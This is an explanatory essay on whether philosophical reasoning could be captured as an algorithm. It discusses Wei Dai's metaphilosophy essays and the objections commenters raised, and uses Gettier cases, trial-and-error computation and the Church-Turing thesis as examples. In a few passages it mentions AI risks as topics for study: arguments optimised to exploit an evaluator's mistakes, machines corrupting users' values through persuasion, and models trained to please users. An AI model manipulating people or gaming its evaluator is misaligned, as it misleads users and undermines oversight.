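# What would count as progress toward a computational theory of philosophical reasoning

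## What would a computational theory of philosophical reasoning be?

A computational theory of philosophical reasoning is an account of that reasoning explicit enough to run as an algorithm and to test. Nobody has produced one. The project belongs to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is, how it works and how it ought to work. Philosophers have long done metaphilosophy in prose, but some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers now want an algorithm. Much of their discussion starts from essays by Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety.

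### An example: the definition of knowledge

A short piece of philosophy from 1963 gives an idea of what such a theory would have to reproduce. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have often tried to list the conditions that make up knowing something. On one standard list, a person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

- P is true;
- S believes P;
- S is justified in believing P.

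The justification condition excludes lucky guesses from knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, William feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails. It does, so his belief was true, but he did not know that the coin would land tails.

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued in three pages that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that someone who justifiably believes P, and accepts Q because P entails it, is justified in believing Q as well. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith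 himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't realise either. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good grounds for it. Yet Gettier thought it clear that Smith does not know it, and most epistemologists have agreed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the definition of knowledge that Gettier attacked was first stated by its critics in the twentieth century, although it is usually said to date back to Plato. The counterexamples are much older. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks to the spot and happens to find water under a rock. People so far apart in time and place arrived at the same kind of case, which is some reason to suspect a repeatable method behind it.

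Gettier presents his cases without explaining how he found them. *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (Zagzebski 1994) partly explains how to construct such cases. The method applies to any ingredient that is supposed to turn true belief into knowledge but does not guarantee truth. A philosopher first imagines a belief that has the ingredient in full but is false through bad luck, then adds an unrelated piece of good luck that makes the belief true. For example, a patient's symptoms and very high antibody levels give his doctor excellent evidence that he has virus X. She is wrong, because an unknown virus is causing the symptoms and the antibodies linger from an old infection. If the patient has also caught virus X, but too recently for it to show, then the doctor's belief is true and justified, but her evidence has nothing to do with the infection that makes it true.

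This recipe is close to an algorithm for writing counterexamples, and it works on many of the repairs that epistemologists proposed after 1963. But a human reader still has to judge that the doctor lacks knowledge, and the recipe doesn't explain why anyone would think of attacking a definition this way or what to do once the attack succeeds. In response to such counterexamples, some philosophers strengthened justification until it entailed truth, some added a clause against luck, and some gave up on defining knowledge. No definition has won wide acceptance. A computational theory would have to cover these choices too.

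### What kind of activity is philosophy?

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy in general, in several overlapping ways. The first is that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions, ones they have no established method for answering. Whether Smith knows about the coins is such a question, since no measurement would settle it.

Dai connects confusion with unfamiliar cases. Machine-learning systems often go wrong when their inputs differ from their training data, and they tend to answer confidently anyway. People sometimes notice that a case is new and feel confused, as when they ask whether moral concern should extend to insects. Philosophical reasoning would then be how people use some principle to extend old judgements to new cases. A commenter on the essay offered a simpler account of the feeling: someone who sees a coin land tails after a thousand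 heads becomes less certain about the coin, and confusion is the signal to explore before betting again. That may well explain how people notice a strange case, but not how they then work out what to think about it.

Dai also suggests that philosophy may be a fully general but painfully slow way of solving problems. Dai gives little support for this, mostly observing that there seems to be no reason to think otherwise. A general but slow method is worth using to find faster methods for whole classes of problems, and Dai interprets the history of philosophy this way. Philosophers stopped trying to answer scientific questions one at a time and worked on scientific method instead. Similarly, they worked on logic for mathematics and decision theory for practical choices. Metaphilosophy would use philosophy to find faster methods for solving philosophical problems.

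Another commenter took the history to show instead that philosophers are good at posing questions and separating out manageable pieces for a science to work on, but bad at answering questions. The record alone hardly decides between the two readings, because one can credit either philosophy or physics for the answers that physics gives. Which reading is right would still matter to anyone writing the algorithm, because a program that divides questions has a different output from one that answers them.

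Philosophy looks to Dai, from the outside, like a debate with no fixed number of rounds. A philosophical argument may always face an objection that nobody had thought of, and that objection may be refuted in turn. A mathematical dispute ends when someone produces a proof that others can check, and Dai compares it to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can verify quickly. These descriptions convey what philosophy is like, but none of them distinguishes philosophical reasoning from other kinds. This is one reason for the charge that the subject is too ill-defined to research.

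### A machine that never announces it has finished

Dai's last comparison comes from computer science. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) defines a "General Turing Machine" that can edit what it has already printed. Such a machine can solve a problem without halting if it edits its output only finitely many times and the output it ends up with is correct.

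Schmidhuber's own example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed that no ordinary algorithm can do this for every program. A General Turing Machine can. It prints 0, meaning "never stops", and begins to simulate the program. If the program stops, the machine overwrites the 0 with a 1. If that happens after a million steps, the output is wrong until then and right afterwards. If the program never stops, the 0 was right from the start. The output always settles on the correct answer, but an observer who reads 0 on the tape cannot tell whether the program will never stop or just hasn't stopped yet.

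The idea is older than Schmidhuber's machine. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what becomes decidable if a procedure may revise its answer any finite number of times and need not signal that it is done. In his definition, a property P is a "trial and error" predicate if there is a computable function f(x, y), where x is the number in question and y the stage of the work, such that:

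- f(x, y) → 1 as y → ∞, if x has P;
- f(x, y) → 0 as y → ∞, if x lacks P.

Putnam separately considered properties that some procedure can settle with at most k revisions, where k is known beforehand. In the halting example, k = 1, so a 1 on the tape is final. An observer who has seen all k revisions knows that the answer won't change. Philosophy as Dai pictures it has no such limit, so a definition of knowledge that has survived ten proposed counterexamples may still be refuted by the eleventh.

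A General Turing Machine solves a problem only if its revisions eventually stop and its final answer is true. Nobody has shown that human philosophy meets either condition. Schmidhuber also proved that no such machine can determine, for every program, whether the program's output will eventually stop changing, even if the machine can revise its verdict. There is therefore no general test for convergence, though someone might still prove that one particular process converges.

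### Proposing, evaluating and updating

To make the difficulty of copying philosophers more concrete, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. A reasoner proposes ideas, arguments and counterarguments; evaluates existing ones; and, based on both, updates a hidden state that changes how the reasoner proposes and evaluates in future.

Gettier's paper fits this three-part model fairly well. The coin story is a proposal. The evaluation includes the verdict that Smith does not know and the judgement that this verdict should outweigh the definition. In the update, epistemologists began checking whether each new definition counted lucky truths as knowledge, and after some decades a number of them came to doubt that knowledge has a definition at all.

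Dai introduced the model to examine a tempting shortcut, which is to train a system to evaluate arguments and then search for the arguments that score best. Dai grants that this might work but sees no grounds for confidence in it, since it discards the human ways of proposing and updating. The search can also turn up arguments that exploit the evaluator's mistakes. Dai thinks machine learning could not easily restore the missing parts, because there are too few examples of original proposals to learn from and nobody can observe the hidden state. The worry about proposals looks weaker now that language models can write philosophical arguments on request. The worry about the hidden state has held up better, because philosophers publish only part of what changed their minds.

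### White-box and black-box approaches

Dai had set out the engineering options earlier, in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). The builders of a powerful AI could try to solve every philosophical problem beforehand and write the answers into the machine. But philosophy is slow, and they would also have to foresee every problem the machine will meet.

People building a machine to do philosophy could take a black-box approach, in which the machine uses the minds of human philosophers without anyone understanding how those minds do philosophy. Training a system to imitate philosophers is also a black-box approach. In a white-box approach, the builders understand philosophy well enough to specify it as an algorithm and program it. A full white-box approach would need a computational theory of philosophical reasoning. Builders with only a partial understanding might combine the two approaches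 by programming what they understand and letting the machine learn the rest from people.

Dai objects to black boxes mainly because it is hard to test or debug something nobody understands. An imitation might agree with philosophers on every question so far and still reach different conclusions in the long run. A commenter defended a black box containing simulated human brains. The simulated people would produce the answers, and others could test them in the usual ways once the technology existed. Dai replied that an AI might have to become enormously powerful before it could run the simulation, and by then it would be too late to test it safely. This is a good objection to plans that leave the brain simulation to the AI, but a weaker one if people develop the simulation first, as the commenter had in mind. Dai doubted that people would manage it in time.

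Dai called the white-box approach perhaps the most promising because so few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence it was beyond human ability. There was also no visible progress. By 2019 Dai was describing the work as having a small chance of a high return, and added that a serious failed attempt would at least be evidence that the problem is hard.

### Description or norm

A descriptive theory of philosophical reasoning would predict how people philosophise, including the errors they make, while a normative theory would specify how they ought to do it. For the coin story, a descriptive theory might predict what share of readers will deny that Smith knows, and a normative theory would determine whether, and how heavily, their verdict ought to count against the definition.

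Dai's wording allows for both a descriptive theory and a normative one. In the discussion under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, the goal is to understand "what we're really doing (or what we should be doing)" in philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics and science. But Dai's purpose requires a normative theory. In the exchange that followed *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019), Dai wanted an AI that could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, to protect against machines that corrupt their users' values by arguing with them. An accurate description of human judgement would not give an AI that ability, because if people reliably accept some fallacy, a machine that reproduces their judgement will accept it too.

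Describing how people do philosophy is still useful as evidence, because their practice is the only example we can study. Dai's hope rests on the idea that people already do philosophy successfully, though very slowly. But deciding which parts of their practice to keep requires a standard, and people can defend a standard only by doing more philosophy.

### Why AI researchers care

A powerful AI would act on some view of what has value, which beings are conscious and how to decide under uncertainty, even if nobody had examined that view. Dai fears that a civilisation guided by wrong views would waste most of what the future could hold. Philosophy has nothing comparable to formal proof in mathematics, where a machine can check every step, or to Solomonoff induction, an idealised standard for learning from data that favours hypotheses short programs can express. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*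 (2023), Dai recounts finding this gap by asking where each theory came from, moving from scientific method to probability, then to decision theory, and then to philosophers doing philosophy. Not all researchers think the gap needs filling before anyone builds a powerful AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Dai that an AI which accepts correction could help its overseers work out metaphilosophy later. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI built without progress on it would probably help little, especially compared with how much it would speed up technology. Shah saw no argument for that, and thought AI might even narrow technology's lead over philosophy, since humans are only just capable of philosophy and machines could have more room to improve on them there.

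## Is the subject too ill-defined to research?

When people say metaphilosophy is too ill-defined to research, they may mean literally that nobody can say which reasoning the subject includes. But they may also mean that nobody could tell a right theory from a wrong one, that nobody needs such a theory, or that finding one would be too hard. A clearer definition would answer the first objection, but not the objection that there is no evidence to test a theory against.

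Most of the criticism comes from online discussions of Dai's essays. Connor Leahy, who was building an AI company at the time, made the broadest criticism in a comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He was deeply interested in the topic and said he would gladly speed up Dai's work. But he thought the concept too broad, doubted that there was a correct way to philosophise, and distrusted abstract reasoning that gets no correction from the real world.

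### Difficulty and priority

Leahy also considered metaphilosophy important but less urgent than regulation and AI safety, because he expected everyone to die unless people made very rapid progress on those two. Dai replied that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome, and that people need better philosophy to make such choices.

Another commenter thought an AI that does what its users intend would solve the problem for them. If they told it to pursue "ethical goodness", it would work hard on philosophy to find out what they meant and keep its options open in the meantime. Dai was less confident that this would happen by default, at least with language models. A model might learn good philosophy from its training data and then lose it when developers train it to please users. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed Dai in *Could AI help solve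 philosophy?* (2026). They were still discussing whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs with crucial questions.

These are disagreements about whether anyone should do the research now. A subject can be well defined and still be very hard or not worth the effort. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running thread of brief posts, Dai guesses that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades. He bases this on the philosophy of mathematics and on metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Both fields are slow, but people in them know roughly what they are arguing about.

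### A category that contains everything

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai concludes that "all roads lead to metaphilosophy". Anyone who starts with a nontrivial problem and keeps asking where its methods come from should end up there. Dai was puzzled that so few people had. Leahy made the same observation but argued that if thinking hard enough about any problem counts as reaching metaphilosophy, the category contains everything, and people who use such a category are usually confused.

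Another comment compares metaphilosophy with the simulation hypothesis, the idea that the world is a computer simulation. If defenders state the hypothesis generally enough, it fits any possible observation, so nobody can refute it or learn anything from it. They defend this version, then talk as if they had established a narrower one with real consequences. A theory of philosophical reasoning could go wrong in the same way. For example, the claim that "philosophy is slow, general problem solving" fits every episode in the history of philosophy.

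Dai did not answer Leahy on this point. When another reader asked whether philosophical reasoning differs in some essential way from other kinds, Dai referred to an earlier essay of guesses, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, but its descriptions don't distinguish philosophical reasoning from other kinds. A commenter gave a better answer by naming a specific metaphilosophical question, whether philosophy's lack of secure foundations is inevitable or can be fixed. People would act differently depending on the answer, so there is something to study even if the subject's boundaries are vague. The vagueness still makes theories of philosophical reasoning hard to test. Einstein's analysis of what it means for two events to be simultaneous might be philosophy or physics, and without a boundary nobody can say whether a theory that doesn't account for it has failed.

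Some critics doubt that philosophy has a natural boundary. One defined it as whatever lacks agreed criteria of success. On this view, people stop calling a field philosophy once they agree on its criteria, and the fields left over at any moment may have little else in common. This critic would start instead from a theory of agents, a mathematical account of systems that learn and act. Such a theory could be used to model particular pieces of philosophising, such as an agent inventing a theory of agents to improve its own thinking, or translating its tacit knowledge into an explicit language. Williamson (2024), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, likewise treats the epistemology of philosophy as general epistemology applied to one more subject.

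If these critics are right, a computational theory of philosophical reasoning may be a theory of reasoning in general. That would hardly matter for Dai's purpose, because an algorithm that reasons well about everything also reasons well about philosophy. Breadth alone is not a defect in a theory. Newton's laws apply to every everyday object, yet they rule out most of the ways those objects could conceivably move. Leahy's complaint is a good objection to a theory that is compatible with everything.

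### No right way to philosophise

Leahy also doubted that people who say "metaphilosophy" mean anything definite by it. He thought people might philosophise as they do because of their inborn tendencies and surroundings, with no right way to do it, just as there may be no right preferences. But he accepted that the opposite could be true, since researchers found something deep and universal when they worked out what computation is.

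Dai agreed that this was "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it. His reply is fair, since a convincing argument that no correct way exists would be a major result in metaphilosophy. Another commenter argued that Leahy's doubt makes the work more urgent. A capable AI might discover the correct way to philosophise unaided, if there is one. Otherwise, the AI's way will depend on how people happened to build it, so people would have to decide which ways they endorse before delegating anything to machines smarter than themselves. Leahy found this reasonable, but thought people should first gain time and improve global coordination.

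Another comment gave two examples of free choices and suggested that good philosophy may involve more. A powerful mind could have almost any final goal, so its builders must take care to give it the ones they want. In Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, the starting probabilities are also partly up to the reasoner. Developers who don't make such choices deliberately will leave them to chance.

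These answers give people a reason to do the research, but they change its goal. Dai wants a normative theory that could overrule common opinion, for example about Newcomb's problem. In this problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Many philosophers would take both, because the money is already in place and the two boxes together always contain a thousand dollars more than the closed box alone. Dai cites the popularity of this choice as a sign that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise the good kind. If there is no correct way to philosophise, Dai can say only that people who take both boxes reason in a way some other people don't endorse.

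A commenter sketched a less drastic possibility, in which the two camps are answering slightly different questions. Two-boxers say which act is most useful in the situation, while one-boxers say which act the most useful general decision procedure would pick. A theory might then explain the disagreement without deciding which camp is right. The commenter offered this only as an illustration, and such an explanation would not settle what an AI should do when faced with the boxes.

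The choice of judges causes a similar problem. A commenter with an undergraduate degree in philosophy responded to Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) by describing the split between analytic philosophers, who prize explicit argument, and phenomenologists, who start from the description of experience. Each side can deny that the other's work is philosophy, so a machine that analytic philosophers considered superhuman might seem worthless to phenomenologists. Dai's partial plan was to solve metaphilosophy for both traditions, probably with analytic methods, and use the results to decide what to do next. A phenomenologist could fairly object that using analytic methods lets one side judge the dispute. Dai supposes that if time runs out, AI developers will choose the training data according to their own taste in philosophy.

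Leahy thought people could talk about good philosophy without believing in a single correct kind. He compared it to training neural networks, where no algorithm is best for every network but some solve the problems people care about better than others. Another commenter objected that nobody can define the problems people care about without assuming some metaphilosophy. That may be true of a complete definition, but engineers routinely compare training algorithms without one, by agreeing on a few tasks and looking at the results. A theory of philosophical reasoning could also use relative standards, provided there are results to look at.

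### Reasoning without feedback

Leahy doubted that there would be any. He thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking them against reality, and that philosophers who don't check will get lost. Physicists build particle accelerators and space telescopes to understand the fundamentals. In his view, someone who wants to understand the fundamentals of philosophy should do something comparably demanding, such as building an institution or a company.

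Dai asked which philosophical questions acting in the world would clarify, and who had ever succeeded that way. Leahy said it had made him much less confused about practical decisions and his own values, but he didn't name a philosophical problem that anyone had solved by it. He also thought Dai had the burden of proof backwards, because people solve most new problems using feedback, and anyone who claims to manage without it should expect suspicion.

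Another critic argued that people learn rules of thumb in areas where they get feedback on their mistakes, then apply them to questions where they don't. Some of the rules still work there, but the error grows with the distance from anything tested. Dai replied that this didn't match the experience of working on decision theory. Dai could think of no such rule there, except perhaps one about applying computer science to philosophy, and said it was too vague to explain any detailed reasoning.

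The critic then offered two examples. The first was the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them all. Suppose someone thinks rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely and also thinks no rain is 60 per cent likely. A bookmaker can sell them two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The buyer pays $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers borrowed this idea from gambling to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. The second example was Socrates, who would argue that virtue is the same in men and women because health and strength are. The critic admitted that such analogies easily go wrong. Still, the examples make the account plausible for at least some philosophical arguments, and they suggest testing whether ways of reasoning that succeed on checkable questions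 also do better on philosophical ones.

Dai has since argued that people do make progress without feedback, but very slowly. Some questions, such as what to value for its own sake, may by their nature offer no quick feedback, and Dai suspects that this is part of what makes a question philosophical. When someone claimed that such questions have only arbitrary answers, Dai replied that this claim gets no feedback from reality either. Logical positivism had the same problem, because its principle that a statement is meaningless unless people can verify it or establish it by logic seems to be neither verifiable nor provable by logic.

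This works against the extreme view, but Leahy held a more moderate one and asked only for suspicion. Dai's main evidence of slow progress is that some work, including Dai's own, looks like progress. Feedback would serve to check that kind of impression.

Judgements about imagined cases may give philosophers a substitute for experiments. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* compared them to observations. Most people would call a grey bird a raven if it were otherwise exactly like one, so being black is not part of the definition. Gettier refuted a definition of knowledge in the same way. Dai asked what happens when people's judgements conflict, when nearly everyone is wrong, or when a case is so new that nobody has a judgement about it. The commenter blamed most conflicts on unclear words or hidden complications in the story, and held that people can't be mistaken about how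 they use a word when they are certain. That may be true of "raven", but it is much less convincing for ethics, where people can be certain and still disagree.

A theory of philosophical reasoning needs feedback about the reasoning, which is easier to get than feedback about the answers. If a theory implies that an objection will lead most epistemologists to give up a definition, and they keep it, the theory has failed, even though nobody knows the right definition. This feedback is most useful for testing descriptive theories. A normative theory also has to cover whether the epistemologists were right to keep the definition, and their behaviour can't settle that.

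A commenter on Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* didn't see how anyone could know that they had solved metaphilosophy, and suggested a plan for such tests. Researchers would build better and better models of metaphilosophy, then check them against each other and against human reasoning that wasn't used to build them. The models wouldn't have to give identical answers, as long as each judged the others' answers acceptable. Dai considered this much riskier than understanding philosophy as well as people understand mathematics, because every model might fail on some class of problems that nobody had yet thought to test. Agreement among the models therefore wouldn't show that the subject is finished, but the tests are still worth running because a model that fails them is wrong.

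### Is the meta level any easier?

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* asked why philosophy should be any different from mathematics, where few people would expect much from someone who couldn't understand the subject and decided to work on metamathematics instead. Another argued that to have good grounds for believing a computation would solve a hard philosophical problem, we must already know a great deal about that problem, or about a wider class of problems that includes it. So philosophers will probably have to solve a good number of ordinary problems in decision theory, metaphysics and epistemology before they can solve metaphilosophy.

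The commenter added that walking is easier than programming a robot to walk, that adding numbers is easier than specifying an algorithm for addition, and that discovering electricity was easier than it would be to develop a philosophy of science complete enough to show how a reasoner could have discovered it.

Dai replied with an analogy from decision theory. Let Y be a complicated decision that we hardly understand, and X an AI that runs on a good decision theory. We could still trust the AI's choice because we understand decisions in general. Arithmetic supports Dai's point, since anyone who understands long multiplication can trust it with two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied.

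The analogy shows that we needn't know much about Y in particular. That is consistent with the argument, on which knowledge of a wider class would also be enough, and a good decision theory is knowledge of that kind. Dai needs to show that people can get the general knowledge without first solving many particular problems. Decision theory is an awkward example because theorists developed it partly by arguing over cases like Newcomb's problem, and Dai thinks it is still unfinished.

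Dai also said that people already know how to do philosophy, though slowly, which in the comparison means they can already walk. This weakens the claim about order. Engineers didn't have to become better walkers before studying walking, and philosophers may already have enough finished work to study. That doesn't make the study easy, since people had been walking for a very long time before anyone could program a robot to do it.

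The same commenter described the most hopeful route they could think of. A community of philosophers with strong technical skills makes a lot of progress on many problems. They notice "generators", procedures that carry over from one field to another and produce many of the solutions. A generator might translate a problem into one of several standard forms and then solve that form. The philosophers then find reasons to expect the generators to work on problems that nobody has studied yet.

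Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases is a modest example of a generator, and she gave a reason to expect it to work on new definitions. But it applies to only one topic, and it refutes answers without supplying any. Dai thought the two of them were close to agreement, with Dai giving somewhat more weight to other routes to a solution. They disagreed about how hard the problem is and what to work on first, but both assumed there was a problem to solve.

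### No small problems to start on

Will Aldred, commenting on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, found Dai's case persuasive but struggled to imagine anyone taking up the work. As far as Aldred knew, no research agenda divided the problem of getting advanced AIs to do philosophy well into scoped subproblems. Aldred added that training programmes for new researchers offered no mentors in it, and that money and status drew promising people elsewhere. A commenter on Dai's earlier essay had similarly argued that new fields attract people by showing that they contain tractable problems, and that Dai had not published the steady stream of partial progress that drew researchers to other theoretical work on AI safety.

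The essay explains why the work is hard to divide up. Image generators of the time often drew hands with too many fingers. Dai expected developers to fix this eventually, because anyone can recognise a bad hand and photograph more good ones. But good philosophy is scarce and slow to produce, and people can't easily tell whether a machine is getting better at it.

In reply to Aldred, Dai suggested a scale of how hard it might be to make AIs competent at philosophy. At the hard end, people would need an explicit understanding of metaphilosophy. Researchers who prefer machine learning could work toward the easier end. They could fine-tune a language model on philosophical reasoning and see how well that works. They could also fine-tune a model purely to persuade, then try subtracting the resulting changes from a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, hoping to make it rely less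 on persuasion that isn't valid reasoning. Or they could design benchmarks that developers can't easily game.

A team could start on any of these now, so the reply answers Aldred's complaint for AI competence in general. It is a weaker answer for a computational theory, because both fine-tuning projects are black-box work and Dai named no subproblem at the hard end of the scale, which is the end that interests Dai. The three-part model offers a way to divide the subject into proposing, evaluating and updating, but a researcher trying to explain how philosophers propose ideas still wouldn't know what counts as a successful explanation.

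Dai also thought small successes could be dangerous. In early 2024 almost nobody trusted AIs to do philosophy, because they were plainly bad at it. If they came to seem better without improving enough to deserve that trust, many more people might trust them, and it would be hard to change those people's minds.

### How narrow should the question be?

In a 2026 forum exchange, a critic of Dai's approach agreed that some people should work on metaphilosophy but wanted a much narrower goal than solving every problem or finding a perfect standard for everything. The critic thought that people could secure perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of the future's value through some philosophy combined with politics, and that this would be far easier than securing all of it. The critic feared that researchers would otherwise set themselves an impossible problem and then use its impossibility to argue for policies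 with serious downsides, such as a pause in AI development.

Another participant replied that if researchers narrow the question too early, they fall back on the assumptions they hoped to escape. People study metaphilosophy partly because their present ways of judging plans may be badly wrong, and they would use those same ways of judging to decide what to leave out. This participant disliked the word "metaphilosophy" because it encourages people to bring their old intuitions about philosophy, and proposed substitutes that are no narrower, such as "rigorous epistemology" and "insight-seeking".

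The two positions are compatible if researchers ask a broad question but start with narrow tests. They could aim for a theory of all philosophical reasoning and first check whether it can reconstruct the debate that followed Gettier's paper. The danger the second participant described would arise if researchers came to care only about that debate, or chose it because their tools already handled it well.

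The critic's worry about policy is another reason to keep the tests narrow. In the discussion under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai hoped that evidence from a serious failed attempt might help persuade people to accept sacrifices such as stopping technological progress. Dai didn't expect the evidence to be very persuasive, and failure at an unlimited task would persuade hardly anyone, because everyone would have expected it. Failure by capable people at a specific task that had looked feasible would be more informative.

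### What the objections require of a milestone

A milestone is a result with stated conditions for passing and failing. Each objection adds a requirement that any proposed milestone for a theory of philosophical reasoning must meet.

| Objection | Condition on a milestone |
|---|---|
| The concept covers everything | It names some reasoning that the theory excludes, or some result that would contradict the theory. |
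| There may be no correct way to philosophise | It says in advance whose standards decide success, and whether people with other standards would accept the result. |
| Abstract reasoning goes astray without feedback | Something other than the theorist's own judgement can show that the theory is wrong. |
| The meta level is no easier | It starts from philosophical work that people already understand, and gives a reason to expect the method to work on new problems. |
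| There are no scoped subproblems | A small team can finish it without solving the rest of metaphilosophy, and says what finishing it would leave unproved. |
| The scope is too wide, or narrowing it restores the old assumptions | The task is narrow, but the result could still show that the researchers' present approach is mistaken. |

Some of these conditions are hard to meet together. A small team can most easily finish and score tasks with quick, clear feedback. If Dai is right that philosophical questions lack such feedback, those tasks may also be the least philosophical.

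## How did other vague subjects become researchable?

Mathematicians had used mechanical methods of calculation since antiquity and could usually recognise one, but until the 1930s they had no exact definition of what made a method mechanical. They then developed one within about five years, and logicians still accept it. Attempts to define good scientific inference have gone less well, and one of the most ambitious, Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, failed. Still, the success with mechanical calculation shows that vagueness alone doesn't make a subject impossible to research.

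### Mechanical calculation before 1936

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes an "effective" method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, finishing after finitely many steps without needing insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. The description is still informal because it doesn't define insight. Alan Turing later compared the phrase "systematic method" to "vegetable", a word people use without trouble until someone asks about tomatoes or coal.

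Mathematicians exactly defined parts of the notion of a calculable function before they defined the whole. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, traces these partial definitions back to Richard Dedekind, who proved in 1888 that one can define a function by giving its first value and a rule for getting each value from the one before. Addition, multiplication and powers all fit this pattern, now called primitive recursion. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a proof that one calculable function does not fit it, so mathematicians knew that their exact definition covered only some of the calculable functions.

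Primitive recursion had to leave out some calculable functions. Suppose a clerk can mechanically list functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each of which always gives a value. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. The clerk can calculate g, but g differs from each fₙ at n, so it isn't on the list. The primitive recursive functions can be listed in this way. This "diagonal" argument threatens any proposed definition of calculability.

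At Princeton, Alonzo Church had invented a notation for functions, the lambda calculus, as part of a new system of logic. His student Stephen Kleene began to explore which functions it could express. Church had almost convinced himself that it couldn't express subtracting one when Kleene found a way in early 1932. The two kept thinking of calculable functions, and Kleene kept finding ways to define them. Church eventually proposed that the notation could express every calculable function.

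Kleene tried to refute this with the diagonal argument but couldn't. Some lambda formulas never produce a value for some inputs, and no mechanical procedure can identify all of them, so the clerk cannot make the list that g requires. Kleene became a supporter overnight. Soon afterwards he and another student, Barkley Rosser, proved that Church's system of logic was inconsistent. The notation for functions survived because it didn't depend on the rest of the system.

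Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church offered to prove that the lambda calculus covered any better definition Gödel could suggest. In 1934 Gödel gave a definition adapted from a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, but he wasn't convinced that it covered everything either. Church and Kleene then proved that it picked out the same functions as Church's.

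### Turing's human computer

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, started from a person doing sums. A "computer" was then a human clerk. Turing took the clerk's work and removed whatever made no difference to the result:

- The clerk can write on a strip of squares, since calculation never really needs two-dimensional paper.
- There are finitely many symbols. With infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
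- The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- There are finitely many relevant states of mind, for much the same reason as with symbols.
- A single step changes at most one symbol, or moves the clerk's attention by a limited distance.

The symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind then determine the next step. Since there are finitely many combinations, one can list them all in a table with the next step for each, and a machine that follows the table will produce the same figures as the clerk. For readers who distrusted talk about states of mind, Turing imagined a clerk who stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to go on, so that the note replaces the state of mind.

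Turing had nearly finished the paper when he learned of the Princeton work, and he added an appendix proving that his definition and Church's were equivalent. This agreement is better evidence than the earlier one between Church's definition and Gödel's, because Church and Gödel had been arguing with each other and so had not worked independently. But equivalent definitions can still share an omission. Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's analysis, which gave a reason to think nothing was missing.

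The new definition also allowed mathematicians to settle a question they already wanted answered. In 1928 David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical method to determine whether any given formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is provable. Anyone who found such a method could have presented it without a general definition of "mechanical method", but proving that none exists required a definition that covered every possible method. Church and Turing independently proved that there is no such method.

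None of this proved that the definition matched the informal notion. Turing thought that arguments for such a match must ultimately appeal to intuition. The logician Emil Post complained that by calling the thesis a definition, Church hid the need to keep checking it. Some later logicians, including Saul Kripke, have argued that the thesis can be proved. Mathematicians used the thesis without waiting for this question to be settled.

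Church argued that finding a counterexample to his definition would mean discovering "an utterly new principle of logic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* quotes this from his letter to Józef Pepis, a Polish logician who believed that some calculable functions fell outside the definition. Church's reason was that, in every system of logic he knew, such a function would have values that nobody could prove. Robin Gandy, a later logician, objected that mathematicians might one day invent a new kind of proof with steps outside the definition. Gandy thought Turing had closed this gap by analysing what a person can do in a single step.

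Turing's example gives some hope that vague subjects can be made precise, but his subject was unusually favourable. Effective methods by definition need no insight, and Turing gave no method for inventing them. Philosophers need insight to propose new ideas, and often to evaluate them. Mathematicians also agreed from the start about clear cases, such as long division being mechanical, whereas philosophers still disagree about which arguments concerning Newcomb's problem are good.

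### Explication

Carnap had a name for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. He called it explication, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he listed four requirements for the new concept:

- **Similarity:** people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- **Exactness:** there are precise rules for using it.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people state many general laws or theorems.
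- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other requirements allow.

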